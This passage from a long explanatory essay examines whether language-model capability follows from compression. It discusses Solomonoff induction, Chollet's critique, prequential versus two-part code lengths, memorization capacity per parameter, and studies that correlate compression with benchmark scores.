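Solomonoff induction avoids part of this problem because it keeps every program that fits the data and gives longer ones less weight. Suppose the possible programs are rules of the form "x > c", where c has at most one decimal place and any c other than 0 takes four extra bits to write. Nine such rules fit Chollet's first two points.

| Rules | Answer at −0.1 | Share of weight before the label | Share after it |
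|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | False | 67% | 0% |
| x > 0.1 and x > −0.1 | False | 8% | 0% |
| x > −0.2, x > −0.3 and so on to x > −0.7 | True | 25% | 100% |

The mixture gives the correct answer a probability of only 25%, so if it had to choose one answer, it would make the same mistake as the shortest program. But encoding the correct answer takes only 2 bits, and every rule that still has weight afterward fits all three points. The shortest program usually makes up most of the total weight, according to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), so the mixture tends to agree with it at first. The mixture's advantage is that it recovers quickly from mistakes.

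Another reply to Chollet is that compressing all the data differs from compressing only the behavior that earned rewards. A child who compressed everything she had seen and heard would have to learn how objects move, how people behave and how language works, even if none of it had earned her a reward. Lossless compression would also let her recover the original data and reinterpret them later. Hutter's prize requires exact reproduction because nobody can say in advance what is noise, and Chollet gives a similar reason for storing data that look useless at the time.

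This reply doesn't help with the points on the line. The learner there has to predict only the labels, so the shortest model of the labels and the shortest successful behavior are the same program.

### What survives for trained networks

Training leaves a neural network with one set of parameters, which can't hold the whole training text. The network keeps whatever reduced its loss and discards most of the rest. Chollet's objection therefore applies to networks to the extent that a new task requires details that never helped with prediction, because those details will probably be missing.

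A network with one set of parameters can still take several hypotheses into account by dividing probability among the continuations they predict, which weakens the objection. Pretraining also scores the model on every token, which is closer to compressing all the data than to compressing rewarded behavior. Chollet's argument applies more directly to later stages of training, when developers reward particular answers.

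A network that comes close to the ideal mixture on average can still fail badly on rare material. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how. Suppose one source always prints the same string of 0s and 1s, makes up a millionth of the training sequences, and can be recognized by its opening. If a network guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening, each guess adds one bit of loss, for a total of 10,000 bits on every sequence from that source. The ideal mixture would lose at most about 20. But because the source is so rare, the random guessing raises the average loss per training sequence by only 0.01 bits, which gives the network almost no training signal to correct the fault.

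In general, suppose a network's loss is η bits per sequence above that of the ideal mixture, and a source has weight w in the training data. Then

extra bits on that source ≤ 1.58 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

The first term comes from the ideal mixture's learning and grows slowly as sources get rarer. The second comes from the network's imperfection and grows much faster. Averaged over all sources by weight, the imperfection adds only η bits, so a model can do very well on average and still fail on an unusual task. Li and Teng's paper is a preprint from October 2026. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked, but the example above is simple enough to verify by hand.

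Under their formula, if developers raise the rare source's share of the training data from a millionth to 1%, the same imperfection of 0.01 bits can add only about 1 or 2 bits on that source instead of thousands. But to do this they have to know beforehand which tasks will matter, and Chollet's argument concerns tasks that nobody foresaw. The formula gives no limit for a task with no weight in the training mixture.

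*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a limit on prediction error that holds even when new data differ from the training data. The limit applies to Bayesian learning, which averages over many settings of a network's parameters, whereas ordinary training ends with one setting.

### The compressor and the compressed result

The Skeptic in Patel's dialogue accepts that intelligence involves the ability to compress, but denies that the compressed result is intelligent. Einstein was smart because he could come up with relativity, and having the theory afterward didn't make him smarter. People today know more biology and physics than Plato did, but that doesn't mean Plato was unintelligent. If gradient descent did the compressing and produced the language model, the model's quality is weak evidence of what it can compress on its own.

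The Skeptic also doubts that gradient descent can find theories like Einstein's. Gradient descent makes many small improvements, each of which lowers the loss a little. Einstein had to find the right equations among countless alternatives that were all equally wrong, so he could not have reached them through a series of small improvements.

Chollet makes a similar distinction between an intelligent system and the skill program it produces, and complains that AI researchers confuse the two. But a trained model can be both. Suppose a developer trains a network on sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 and half from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.1, and nothing identifies the coin except the tosses themselves. To reach the lowest possible loss, the network has to infer the coin from the tosses so far. If a new sequence starts with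 1s, the best predictions are these:

| 1s seen so far | Probability of another 1 | Bits to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The network's parameters stay the same throughout. Its predictions improve because it has more tosses to work from, so it compresses a sequence it has never seen by learning about it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Gradient descent has produced a network that can itself learn, but only about the two kinds of coin in its training data.

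A broader range of training data should produce a more general learner. Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) used this idea to try to approximate Solomonoff induction in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. If the programs had unlimited length and running time, a network that learned their outputs perfectly would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's mixture.

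Larger networks did better. The largest Transformer matched the best possible predictor on data from a simpler family of random sources, for which that predictor is known. The networks weren't given the random programs, but they needed fewer bits for each program's output than a limit based on the program's length. Grau-Moya and colleagues call that limit rather loose, so beating it doesn't show that the networks were close to ideal.

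Two other tests gave weaker results. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The Transformers also failed to generalize when the sequences grew from the 256 symbols used in training to 1,024. Long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, did best on the longer sequences from the simpler sources. A predictor that had found the rule behind a sequence should continue it correctly to any length. The Transformers' failure resembles Chollet's example of a network that learned to sort five numbers and needed retraining to sort ten.

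Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models might roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, extends the argument. It argues that learning to predict the next token across many tasks trains a model to infer from the prompt what kind of process is generating the text. Human text also has an advantage over random programs as training data, because it concerns things people want to do, and few random programs do anything people would find useful.

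Solomonoff's theory has no separate training stage, because it predicts a single sequence from the beginning. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, objects that this leaves out training on a collection of documents. Joining the documents into one sequence can create patterns that are in none of them, such as alphabetical order. Young's version starts with a weighted collection of universal computers, each favoring different programs, and gives more weight to the computers that make the training documents likely. Young proves that the result is still a Solomonoff predictor. In effect, training chooses a programming language in which documents like these have short descriptions, which in Chollet's terms gives the predictor better priors.

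As the collection of documents grows, the average excess error of Young's predictor falls to zero. This guarantee covers new documents from the same source as the training documents, so it may not hold for a new kind of problem.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. It argues that they learn the statistics of text, not the processes that generate it, and reports a case in which better compression did not mean better access to the generating process. For example, a statistical compressor misses the short program behind the digits of π. A fair test would use sequences that are equally hard to compress statistically but come from programs of very different lengths, and check whether the model better predicts those from shorter programs. Success on random coin-like sources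 doesn't meet this standard, because a good statistical method can achieve it.

These results only partly answer the Skeptic's claim. A trained network can itself be a compressor, and small networks have learned to compress simple sources nearly perfectly. The Skeptic could still say that language models learn well only from prompts that resemble their training data.

### Whether shorter hypotheses are the right ones to prefer

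Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the preference for short hypotheses. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he recommends the weakest hypothesis that gives the right answers for the known cases, meaning the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities. He argues that success on new cases depends on what a hypothesis allows, not on its length, which varies with how it is written down.

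Suppose ten outcomes lie outside the cases seen so far. Any combination of them might be correct for a future task, so there are 1,024 possible tasks. A hypothesis that allows six of these outcomes is compatible with the 64 tasks that use only those six, or 6%. A hypothesis that allows eight is compatible with 256 tasks, or 25%. If every task is equally likely, the weaker hypothesis, which allows eight outcomes, is four times as likely to work, regardless of which one is shorter. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalized 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest.

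The proof depends mainly on the assumption that every task is equally likely. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet uses against universal measures of intelligence, makes a similar assumption about learning problems. Most combinations of outcomes have no pattern, so if all were equally likely, compressing past data would not help with new data. If tasks with simple patterns are more common in practice, a preference for short hypotheses can help. The experiments were also very small.

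Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that simple patterns are more common in real data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, they point out that almost every data set drawn at random from all possible ones is incompressible, whereas real data sets usually compress well. They also find that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. If real data tend to be simple and networks are biased toward simplicity, the No Free Lunch theorem does not prevent one method from learning many different things.

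Bennett accepts that short hypotheses often generalize well, but explains it differently. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he argues that any hypothesis can be short in some language. A system with limited space, such as an animal shaped by natural selection, benefits from giving its shortest forms to the hypotheses that are useful in the most situations. Short hypotheses then generalize because they are weak, and their length has no effect of its own. His explanation is compatible with the finding that networks favor simplicity, since researchers design networks that work on many kinds of data and discard those that don't.

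Even if simple patterns are more common, the simplest one isn't always right. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions image classifiers that rely on local texture instead of a picture's overall content. A rule based on texture can be simpler and work on the training images but fail on others. Outside knowledge can also count against the shortest hypothesis. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes data that consist entirely of zeros. The minimum description length principle selects a source that prints only zeros, but Bayes's rule can select a fair coin if the coin was likely enough at the start. If the odds in favor of a fair coin started at a million to one, they would still be about 977 to one after ten zeros in a row.

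It therefore makes sense for a learner that knows nothing else about a problem to prefer shorter descriptions, provided that its language describes common patterns in the world briefly. A person who already has relevant knowledge, which Chollet would count among the priors, should use it.

### How far the accounts converge

Summify reports that Chollet is now searching for the shortest symbolic model. This is easier to reconcile with his 2019 argument if he means to compress everything the learner has observed and to search again when new data arrive, because in 2019 he objected to a fixed program that kept only what past situations had required. The points on the line are still a problem for him, because the shortest rule for the first two labels would fail there however it was found.

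In the ideal case, the two accounts also nearly agree about efficiency. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that if a program of N bits generates a sequence, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors before it predicts the rest perfectly. An ideal compressor therefore needs little experience, which is what Chollet asks of an intelligent system. Training by gradient descent needs much more. Patel's Skeptic notes that a child who hears that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a language model has to be trained on the idea many times in many contexts.

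Unlike final loss, a model's prequential code length reflects how much experience the model needed, because it includes the extra bits used while the model was still predicting poorly. Suppose two learners both use 3 bits per symbol at first and 1 bit once they have learned the pattern. If one takes 1,000 symbols to learn it and the other takes a million, they end with the same loss, but the faster learner has used 2,000 extra bits and the slower one about 2 million. The message also includes the training program, so built-in knowledge and slow learning both make it longer. Its length is closer to Chollet's measure than the loss figures in scaling laws are.

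Developers who scale up pretraining compress trillions of tokens before anyone has set the task, and hope that the resulting model will contain what the task requires. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), a project inspired by the Hutter Prize, does the compression after the task is set. It fits an untrained neural network to the puzzle it has to solve, so the puzzle is the only experience it uses. Both methods treat learning as compression, but Chollet's measure would rate them very differently, because a pretrained model may have extensive priors about such puzzles, while the untrained network has almost none.

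The length of the task matters too. Solomonoff's guarantee limits the total number of errors over a sequence that may never end. A learner that makes 20 mistakes before it finds the rule does extremely well over a million symbols, but on a puzzle with three examples it would run out of examples before finding the rule.

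## Whether better compression goes with more capability

Language models that compress text better mostly also do better at tasks, when researchers measure both. The link is weaker for individual tasks, and it depends on which text the models compress.

### Language models on images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested language models on images and speech as well as on Wikipedia. They assembled a gigabyte of 32-by-64-pixel grayscale patches from ImageNet photographs and a gigabyte of short clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. Each language model predicted the raw bytes in 2,048-byte pieces, and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to compress the data. The ordinary compressors below could use more of each file at once. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

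| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
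| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC, both standard lossless formats, although DeepMind had trained it almost entirely on text. The abstract of "Language Modeling Is Compression" gives it still lower rates, 43.4% of raw size for images and 16.4% for speech. The model's parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns in each piece of data from the bytes it had already read. Its compression improved as it read further into a piece.

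The small Transformers were trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, and they compressed other kinds of data badly. When Delétang and colleagues increased the models' size from 200,000 to 3.2 million parameters, the compressed Wikipedia file shrank from 30.9% of its original size to 17.0%, but the speech file went from 147% of its original size to 228%. A model can therefore get better at compressing one kind of data while getting worse at another. Larger versions of Chinchilla improved on all three kinds of data, probably in large part because they were trained on a wider range of text.

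In *Lossless data compression by large models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2025, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains with their system LMCompress. It doubled the compression ratios of standard formats for images, audio and video, and quadrupled that of the older program bz2 for text. They attribute the gains to the models' understanding of the data. The result shows that large models can compress data very well, but comparing compression ratios doesn't test whether models that compress better are also more capable.

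### Compressors that can't predict

Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor, but it is harder to get a good predictor from a good compressor. Gzip's code lengths can serve as predictions, as described in the first section. Delétang and colleagues used them to continue half-finished images, and the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that a good compressor can be turned into a good predictor if the compressor is monotone. A monotone compressor keeps texts in alphabetical order, so if one text comes before another, its code does too. Arithmetic coding has this property. They showed that a predictor whose expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy gives a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits, and that a monotone compressor within δ bits gives a predictor within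 δ bits. These margins apply to a whole text, however long it is.

Turning a compressor into a predictor starts with feeding random bits to the decompressor. A text with a code of ℓ bits comes out with a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, so short codes become high probabilities. To get the probability of each next token, the predictor must also add up the probabilities of all texts that start in a given way. In a monotone code, the random strings that produce those texts form one unbroken range. A program can find both ends of the range by binary search, and the range's width gives the probability. If the codes were in no particular order, the program might have to check every possible text.

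A perfect compressor can fail to give a good predictor. Suppose that each text consists of 10,000 bits produced by a cipher from a random 1,000-bit key, followed by the key itself. The compressor reads to the end and keeps only the key, and the decompressor runs the cipher again to recover the rest. Each text then takes 1,000 bits, which is its entropy. A predictor that reads from left to right has to predict the cipher's output before it reaches the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient method can do this, so the predictor uses about 10,000 bits on the output alone.

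Mazor and colleagues proved that gaps of this kind exist if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy for a computer to calculate but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. Without them, any efficient compressor would yield a nearly equivalent predictor for data that a program can generate efficiently.

The method that Delétang and colleagues used has another weakness. It predicts the next symbol by comparing how long the compressed text becomes when each possible symbol is added. Those lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the predicted odds between two symbols can only be powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8 to 1. If the true odds are 60 to 40, the closest available odds are 2 to 1, which wastes 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols. The new construction avoids this accumulated loss.

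The theorem makes the slogan "language modeling is compression" more exact by equating low loss with a particular kind of efficient compression. It does not establish whether low loss leads to success at tasks.

### Two ways to charge for a model

The last column of the table above includes the model in the compressed file, for a receiver who doesn't already have it. Chinchilla 70B saves 30 megabytes more than the 1-billion-parameter version on a gigabyte of text, but its parameters take up 138 gigabytes more. The larger model would need to compress 4.6 terabytes of similar text to make up the difference. The Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, which takes up only 6.4 megabytes, has the best total in the table. Delétang and colleagues found that when the model is counted, each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save. The best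 size rises with the amount of text.

Prequential coding gives a different answer, because it charges for the bits wasted during learning instead of for the parameters. If p_i is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 items, the code length is

L_preq = sum over i of −log2 p_i(item i)

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how much the choice of code matters. A sender must transmit the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits to a receiver who already has the pictures. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network's parameters in full takes more than 8.6 million bits, and even networks shrunk for small devices take more than 400,000. With the prequential code, the sender transmits the first few labels without a model, trains a network on them, uses it to encode the next block, and then retrains on everything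 sent so far. This takes 4,100 bits in total.

On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the prequential code took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 without a model. The final networks also correctly classified 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new photographs.

A prequential code encodes each label using the predictions of a model trained only on earlier examples, so the code is short only if the model can predict labels it hasn't seen. A large network can memorize random labels and reach zero loss on them, but it can't predict each label better than chance before training on it, so the code is no shorter than it would be without the network. A low loss on training data is therefore weak evidence of learning.

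The two methods also give different results for scaling. The table below applies Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula to a training set of 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, and gives sizes in gigabytes. It assumes that the formula describes the loss throughout training, which is only roughly true.

| Parameters | Text, coded with the final model | Parameters, at two bytes each | Two-part total | Extra bits while learning | Prequential total |
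|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 514 | 14 | 528 | 16 | 530 |
| 70 billion | 489 | 140 | 629 | 16 | 505 |
| 700 billion | 478 | 1,400 | 1,878 | 16 | 494 |

Under the two-part code, the total message for this text is shortest with a model of about 8 billion parameters. Under the prequential code, each larger model gives a shorter message. The results differ because the two-part message includes every parameter, useful or not, while the length of the prequential message depends only on how well the model predicts the text.

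The claim that scaling is compression is about training, when a model learns to predict text it hasn't yet trained on. Prequential code length measures exactly that, so it suits the claim better than the two-part code with stored parameters. The two-part code suits a contest like the Hutter Prize, where a large decompressor could contain the text being compressed. Neither method counts computation. In the table, going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters shortens the prequential message by about 2% but takes roughly ten times as much computing.

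Several researchers have tried to estimate the model's own description length from the prequential code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains the idea with a plot of the loss during training, where the area under the whole curve is the length of the message and the part above the final loss estimates the length of the model. In the table above, that part is the 16 gigabytes of extra bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate but warns that it isn't rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) supplies part of the missing proof by showing that the extra bits set an upper limit on the length of one kind of description of the trained parameters, in which parameters that the training method tends to produce get shorter codes.

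### How much a parameter can store

A computer uses 16 bits to store each parameter of a network, but a trained network holds far less information per parameter than that. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit by training models on random data, which have no regularities, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. As the data set grew, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

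Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. Capacity evidently depends on the material and the training method, but in each case it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Even the highest figure implies that large models can't compress much of their training text by memorizing it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters could hold about 3 gigabytes, while its 2 trillion training tokens would take several hundred gigabytes even after good compression. Most of the model's compression of that text must therefore come from regularities it can use many times. These could be shallow, such as spelling and common phrases, or deeper, like those the argument from the last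 bits depends on.

On a small data set the same capacity is a problem, because a model can lower its training loss by storing the examples. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized examples until they reached capacity. With more data than they could store, they memorized less of each example and began to generalize. This supports the point that compression forces a learner to find general rules, but only when the data exceed the model's capacity. Adding parameters without adding data reduces the need to generalize.

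The capacity figures also affect both accounting methods. If each parameter took 3.6 bits instead of 16, the best model size in the two-part code example above would rise from about 8 billion to about 23 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters couldn't store all 16 gigabytes that the prequential code adds for learning. At least 80% of those extra bits would have to come from slow learning, and the trained model would not contain them.

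### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest direct test of the link in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They compared the compression of 31 public models from many organizations with each model's average score on 12 standard benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

For each of these areas, Huang and colleagues collected about 100 million characters of matching text: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They chose the newest text available, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured bits per character and gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. They ran all the benchmarks with the same software and used only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions.

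Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would be a perfect line. On average, models' scores were 3.1 percentage points away from the overall line, about as much as rewording a prompt can change a score. The correlation was also strong on individual benchmarks, at −0.95 for the trivia test TriviaQA, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for the common-sense test HellaSwag, on which most models already scored above 80%. Two models with unusual designs, Mixtral and Jamba, were close to the line for programming.

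The correlation was strong only when the text matched the task. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, which uses exam questions, it strengthened to −0.93 when they measured compression on textbooks. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. A model's compression of one kind of text therefore indicates how well it handles similar material, but is a poor measure of its general intelligence.

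Some models scored higher than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that the three Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions. To check, they looked at the tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were fairly high, the model had probably been trained on the question. The probabilities were unusually high for the Qwen models on two mathematics benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues left those models out of the mathematics results. DeepSeek's programming models also consistently scored higher than predicted, but the check found nothing unusual, so they kept these models in.

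Leaving Qwen out was reasonable, because the evidence came from a separate test and not from the scores. Qwen's case does show that developers can raise a benchmark score without improving compression to match. This is Chollet's complaint about benchmarks, and it suggests one advantage of compression as a measure. Compression can be tested on text written after a model was trained, and such text is easy to collect.

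### What a correlation across models can't show

A correlation of −0.93 doesn't establish that better compression causes higher scores. Developers who spend more on computing and clean their data more carefully would improve both. Testing for causation would require changing a model's compression while keeping everything else the same, which is hard because nearly any change that affects compression also affects what the model knows.

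The straight-line fit is also weaker evidence than it would be if it came from 31 unrelated models. Only 19 of the 31 were tested on all 12 benchmarks, because the specialized programming and mathematics models were tested only in their own areas. Those 19 came from nine series, and models in a series share much of their design and training data.

The line may not be straight over a wider range either. Huang and colleagues limited their claim to well-trained models and short contexts. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested programming models on more languages and kinds of task, and gave each base model the same light training in formatting answers to make the comparison fair. They found a logarithmic curve and suggested that the earlier straight line was one end of it.

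The restriction to base models matters because most people use models that have been trained further to give helpful answers. These models are no longer general-purpose predictors of text, so a chatbot can be more useful than its base model but compress ordinary documents worse.

All 12 benchmarks also measure skill at familiar kinds of tasks. A model could do well on them because its pretraining covered similar questions, so the correlation can't show whether models that compress better would also learn a new task from fewer examples. In Chollet's terms, the study links compression to skill but doesn't test whether it is linked to intelligence.

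### Tasks that don't follow the loss

Averages hide much of the variation between tasks. In their 2025 reanalysis of 46 tasks from an earlier study, Lourie and colleagues found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (the 39% mentioned in the first section). Scores on the other 28 declined, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or didn't change.

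Measured capability can jump suddenly even when prediction improves steadily, for example when a model gets credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right.

| Probability of each correct token | Bits per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 60% |

The first improvement saves 0.68 bits per token but barely helps, while the next two together save only 0.25 bits and turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Some jumps like this would disappear if the measure gave partial credit, but Lourie and colleagues report that others remain whatever the measure.

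The text used to measure loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups' scores followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because the C4 models predicted code badly, which did little harm to their HellaSwag scores. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

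Three of the ten tasks that appeared in two studies showed different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, one study found steady improvement and the other found scores that rose and fell, perhaps because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in one study because that study's models had too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run the tests.

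These results don't necessarily contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged over benchmarks, matched the text to the task and left out weak models, whose scores are mostly noise. These choices all make the relation between compression and capability smoother. They are sensible for comparing strong models, but less so for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

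The link between compression and capability is strongest when the training data stay the same. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same capability whenever they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, design, training settings and tokenizer. So if a developer adds parameters and keeps the data the same, the loss is a good guide to whether the larger model has improved. Scores on individual tasks can still jump or fall as the loss goes down, even if models with the same loss get the same scores.

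### Lower loss with less stored knowledge

Loss and task performance diverge more clearly in a study of training context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books. They varied only the length of the training context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

Models scored highest on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on multiple-choice questions answered from memory when trained with windows of about 2,048 tokens. Their loss on a separate set of texts was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. Between those two lengths, longer windows made the models better at compression but worse at the tasks. This happened at all four model sizes, even though training with longer windows used more computing.

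Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model can predict a word either by using a fact stored in its parameters or by finding that fact earlier in the text. With a long context window, the fact is often in the text, so training puts less pressure on the model to store it. For instance, a character's name may appear dozens of times in a chapter, and a model that copies it saves as many bits as one that has learned something about the character.

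They tested this more directly by giving Qwen3 models extra training on exam questions. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the right subject. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test supplied helpful documents, but they did worse when it supplied none and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

The tests may explain part of the pretraining result, because their questions were short and suited models trained on short passages. The models were also small. Still, the study shows that the same saving in bits can come from different abilities, and a benchmark may require only one of them.

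### Measuring efficiency and whole systems

Loss also leaves out what a model costs to run. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, combine the two in one score:

information capacity = (bits saved per token + b) / log2(computation per token)

The bits saved are the text's original size minus its compressed size, and b is a constant. Yuan and colleagues measured 56 open models and found that models of different sizes in the same series had nearly the same score. They chose b to produce this result, setting it at −24 for their mixed text. Without b, larger models in a series scored lower. But the same value worked for all the main series they studied, which wasn't guaranteed.

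If the score is constant within a series, every doubling of computation per token saves the same number of additional bits. A developer could then measure one model and estimate how well a larger or smaller one would compress. Yuan and colleagues also found that the score correlated with benchmark results, and that many models were much more efficient in some languages than others.

Many AI products now combine a model with search, tools and programs that check its answers. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend code length to these systems. The sender and receiver have the same system, and the sender transmits only what the receiver's system needs to reproduce an acceptable answer. For example, if one of 1,024 numbered attempts succeeds, the sender can transmit its number in 10 bits, plus one bit to indicate that it is using this method. They measure a tool's value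 by the average number of bits it saves.

Code length can reveal progress that a success rate would miss. If a new tool raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the system still nearly always fails, but the answer takes about 10 fewer bits to specify. Qin and Zhang tried five small examples, including chess moves, protein sequences and questions answered using retrieved documents. Tools and other components shortened the code in all five, though Qin and Zhang present the results as exploratory. Since the code length doesn't include the system, a database that contained every answer would look extremely intelligent. The Hutter Prize avoids this problem by counting the decompressor.

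### Compression that differs from human understanding

People also compress what they experience, losing some of the detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The paper compares how language models and people group words into concepts. The models formed broad categories similar to human ones, such as birds or furniture, but were worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. By the paper's measures, the models compressed more heavily than people, who kept more detail that might be useful later.

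Shani and colleagues caution that their measures don't cover all of human abstraction. They also study compression that discards information, by grouping words into concepts, whereas the code lengths in the rest of this debate are for compression that reproduces the data exactly. A model could have a low loss on text and still organize concepts differently from a person. The finding is therefore evidence that compressing well doesn't make a system think like a human, but it has less bearing on whether the system is capable.

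Hector Zenil and colleagues introduced *SuperARC* (2025), a test based on Kolmogorov complexity in which a model has to find a short program or rule that generates a sequence. This task is closer to Solomonoff's ideal than predicting text is. They reported that language models did poorly, that newer versions weren't reliably better than older ones, and that the models seemed to depend on memorization. Their own hybrid method, which combines neural networks with a search through small programs, did better.

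SuperARC's comparison of language models with its own method is weak, because it used short binary sequences, and the method and the test come from the same theory of short programs. A system built to search for such programs has a clear advantage on that test and might be useless for writing software or answering questions. The language models also dated from early 2025 or before. SuperARC does add a task where statistical regularities help little, so a model with a very low loss on human text can still fail it.

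## When the structure in the data runs out

Larger models can keep improving only while their training data contain structure they haven't learned. Progress could stop because developers run out of text, because models have learned all the structure in it, or because the remaining structure takes too much computing to find. These limits are independent. A record of fair coin tosses can be arbitrarily long and still contain nothing to learn. A short program and a key can reproduce all the output of a secure cipher, so that output has plenty of structure, but no learner could discover the program and key with a feasible amount of computing.

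### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are good enough for training, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

The date depends on how developers divide their computing between parameters and text. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large model trained with the same amount of computing, so developers often use more text than would give the lowest loss. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and estimate that Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

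| Training policy | Year the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| Lowest loss for the computing used | 2028 |
| Overtrained 5 times | 2027 |
| Overtrained 100 times | 2025 |

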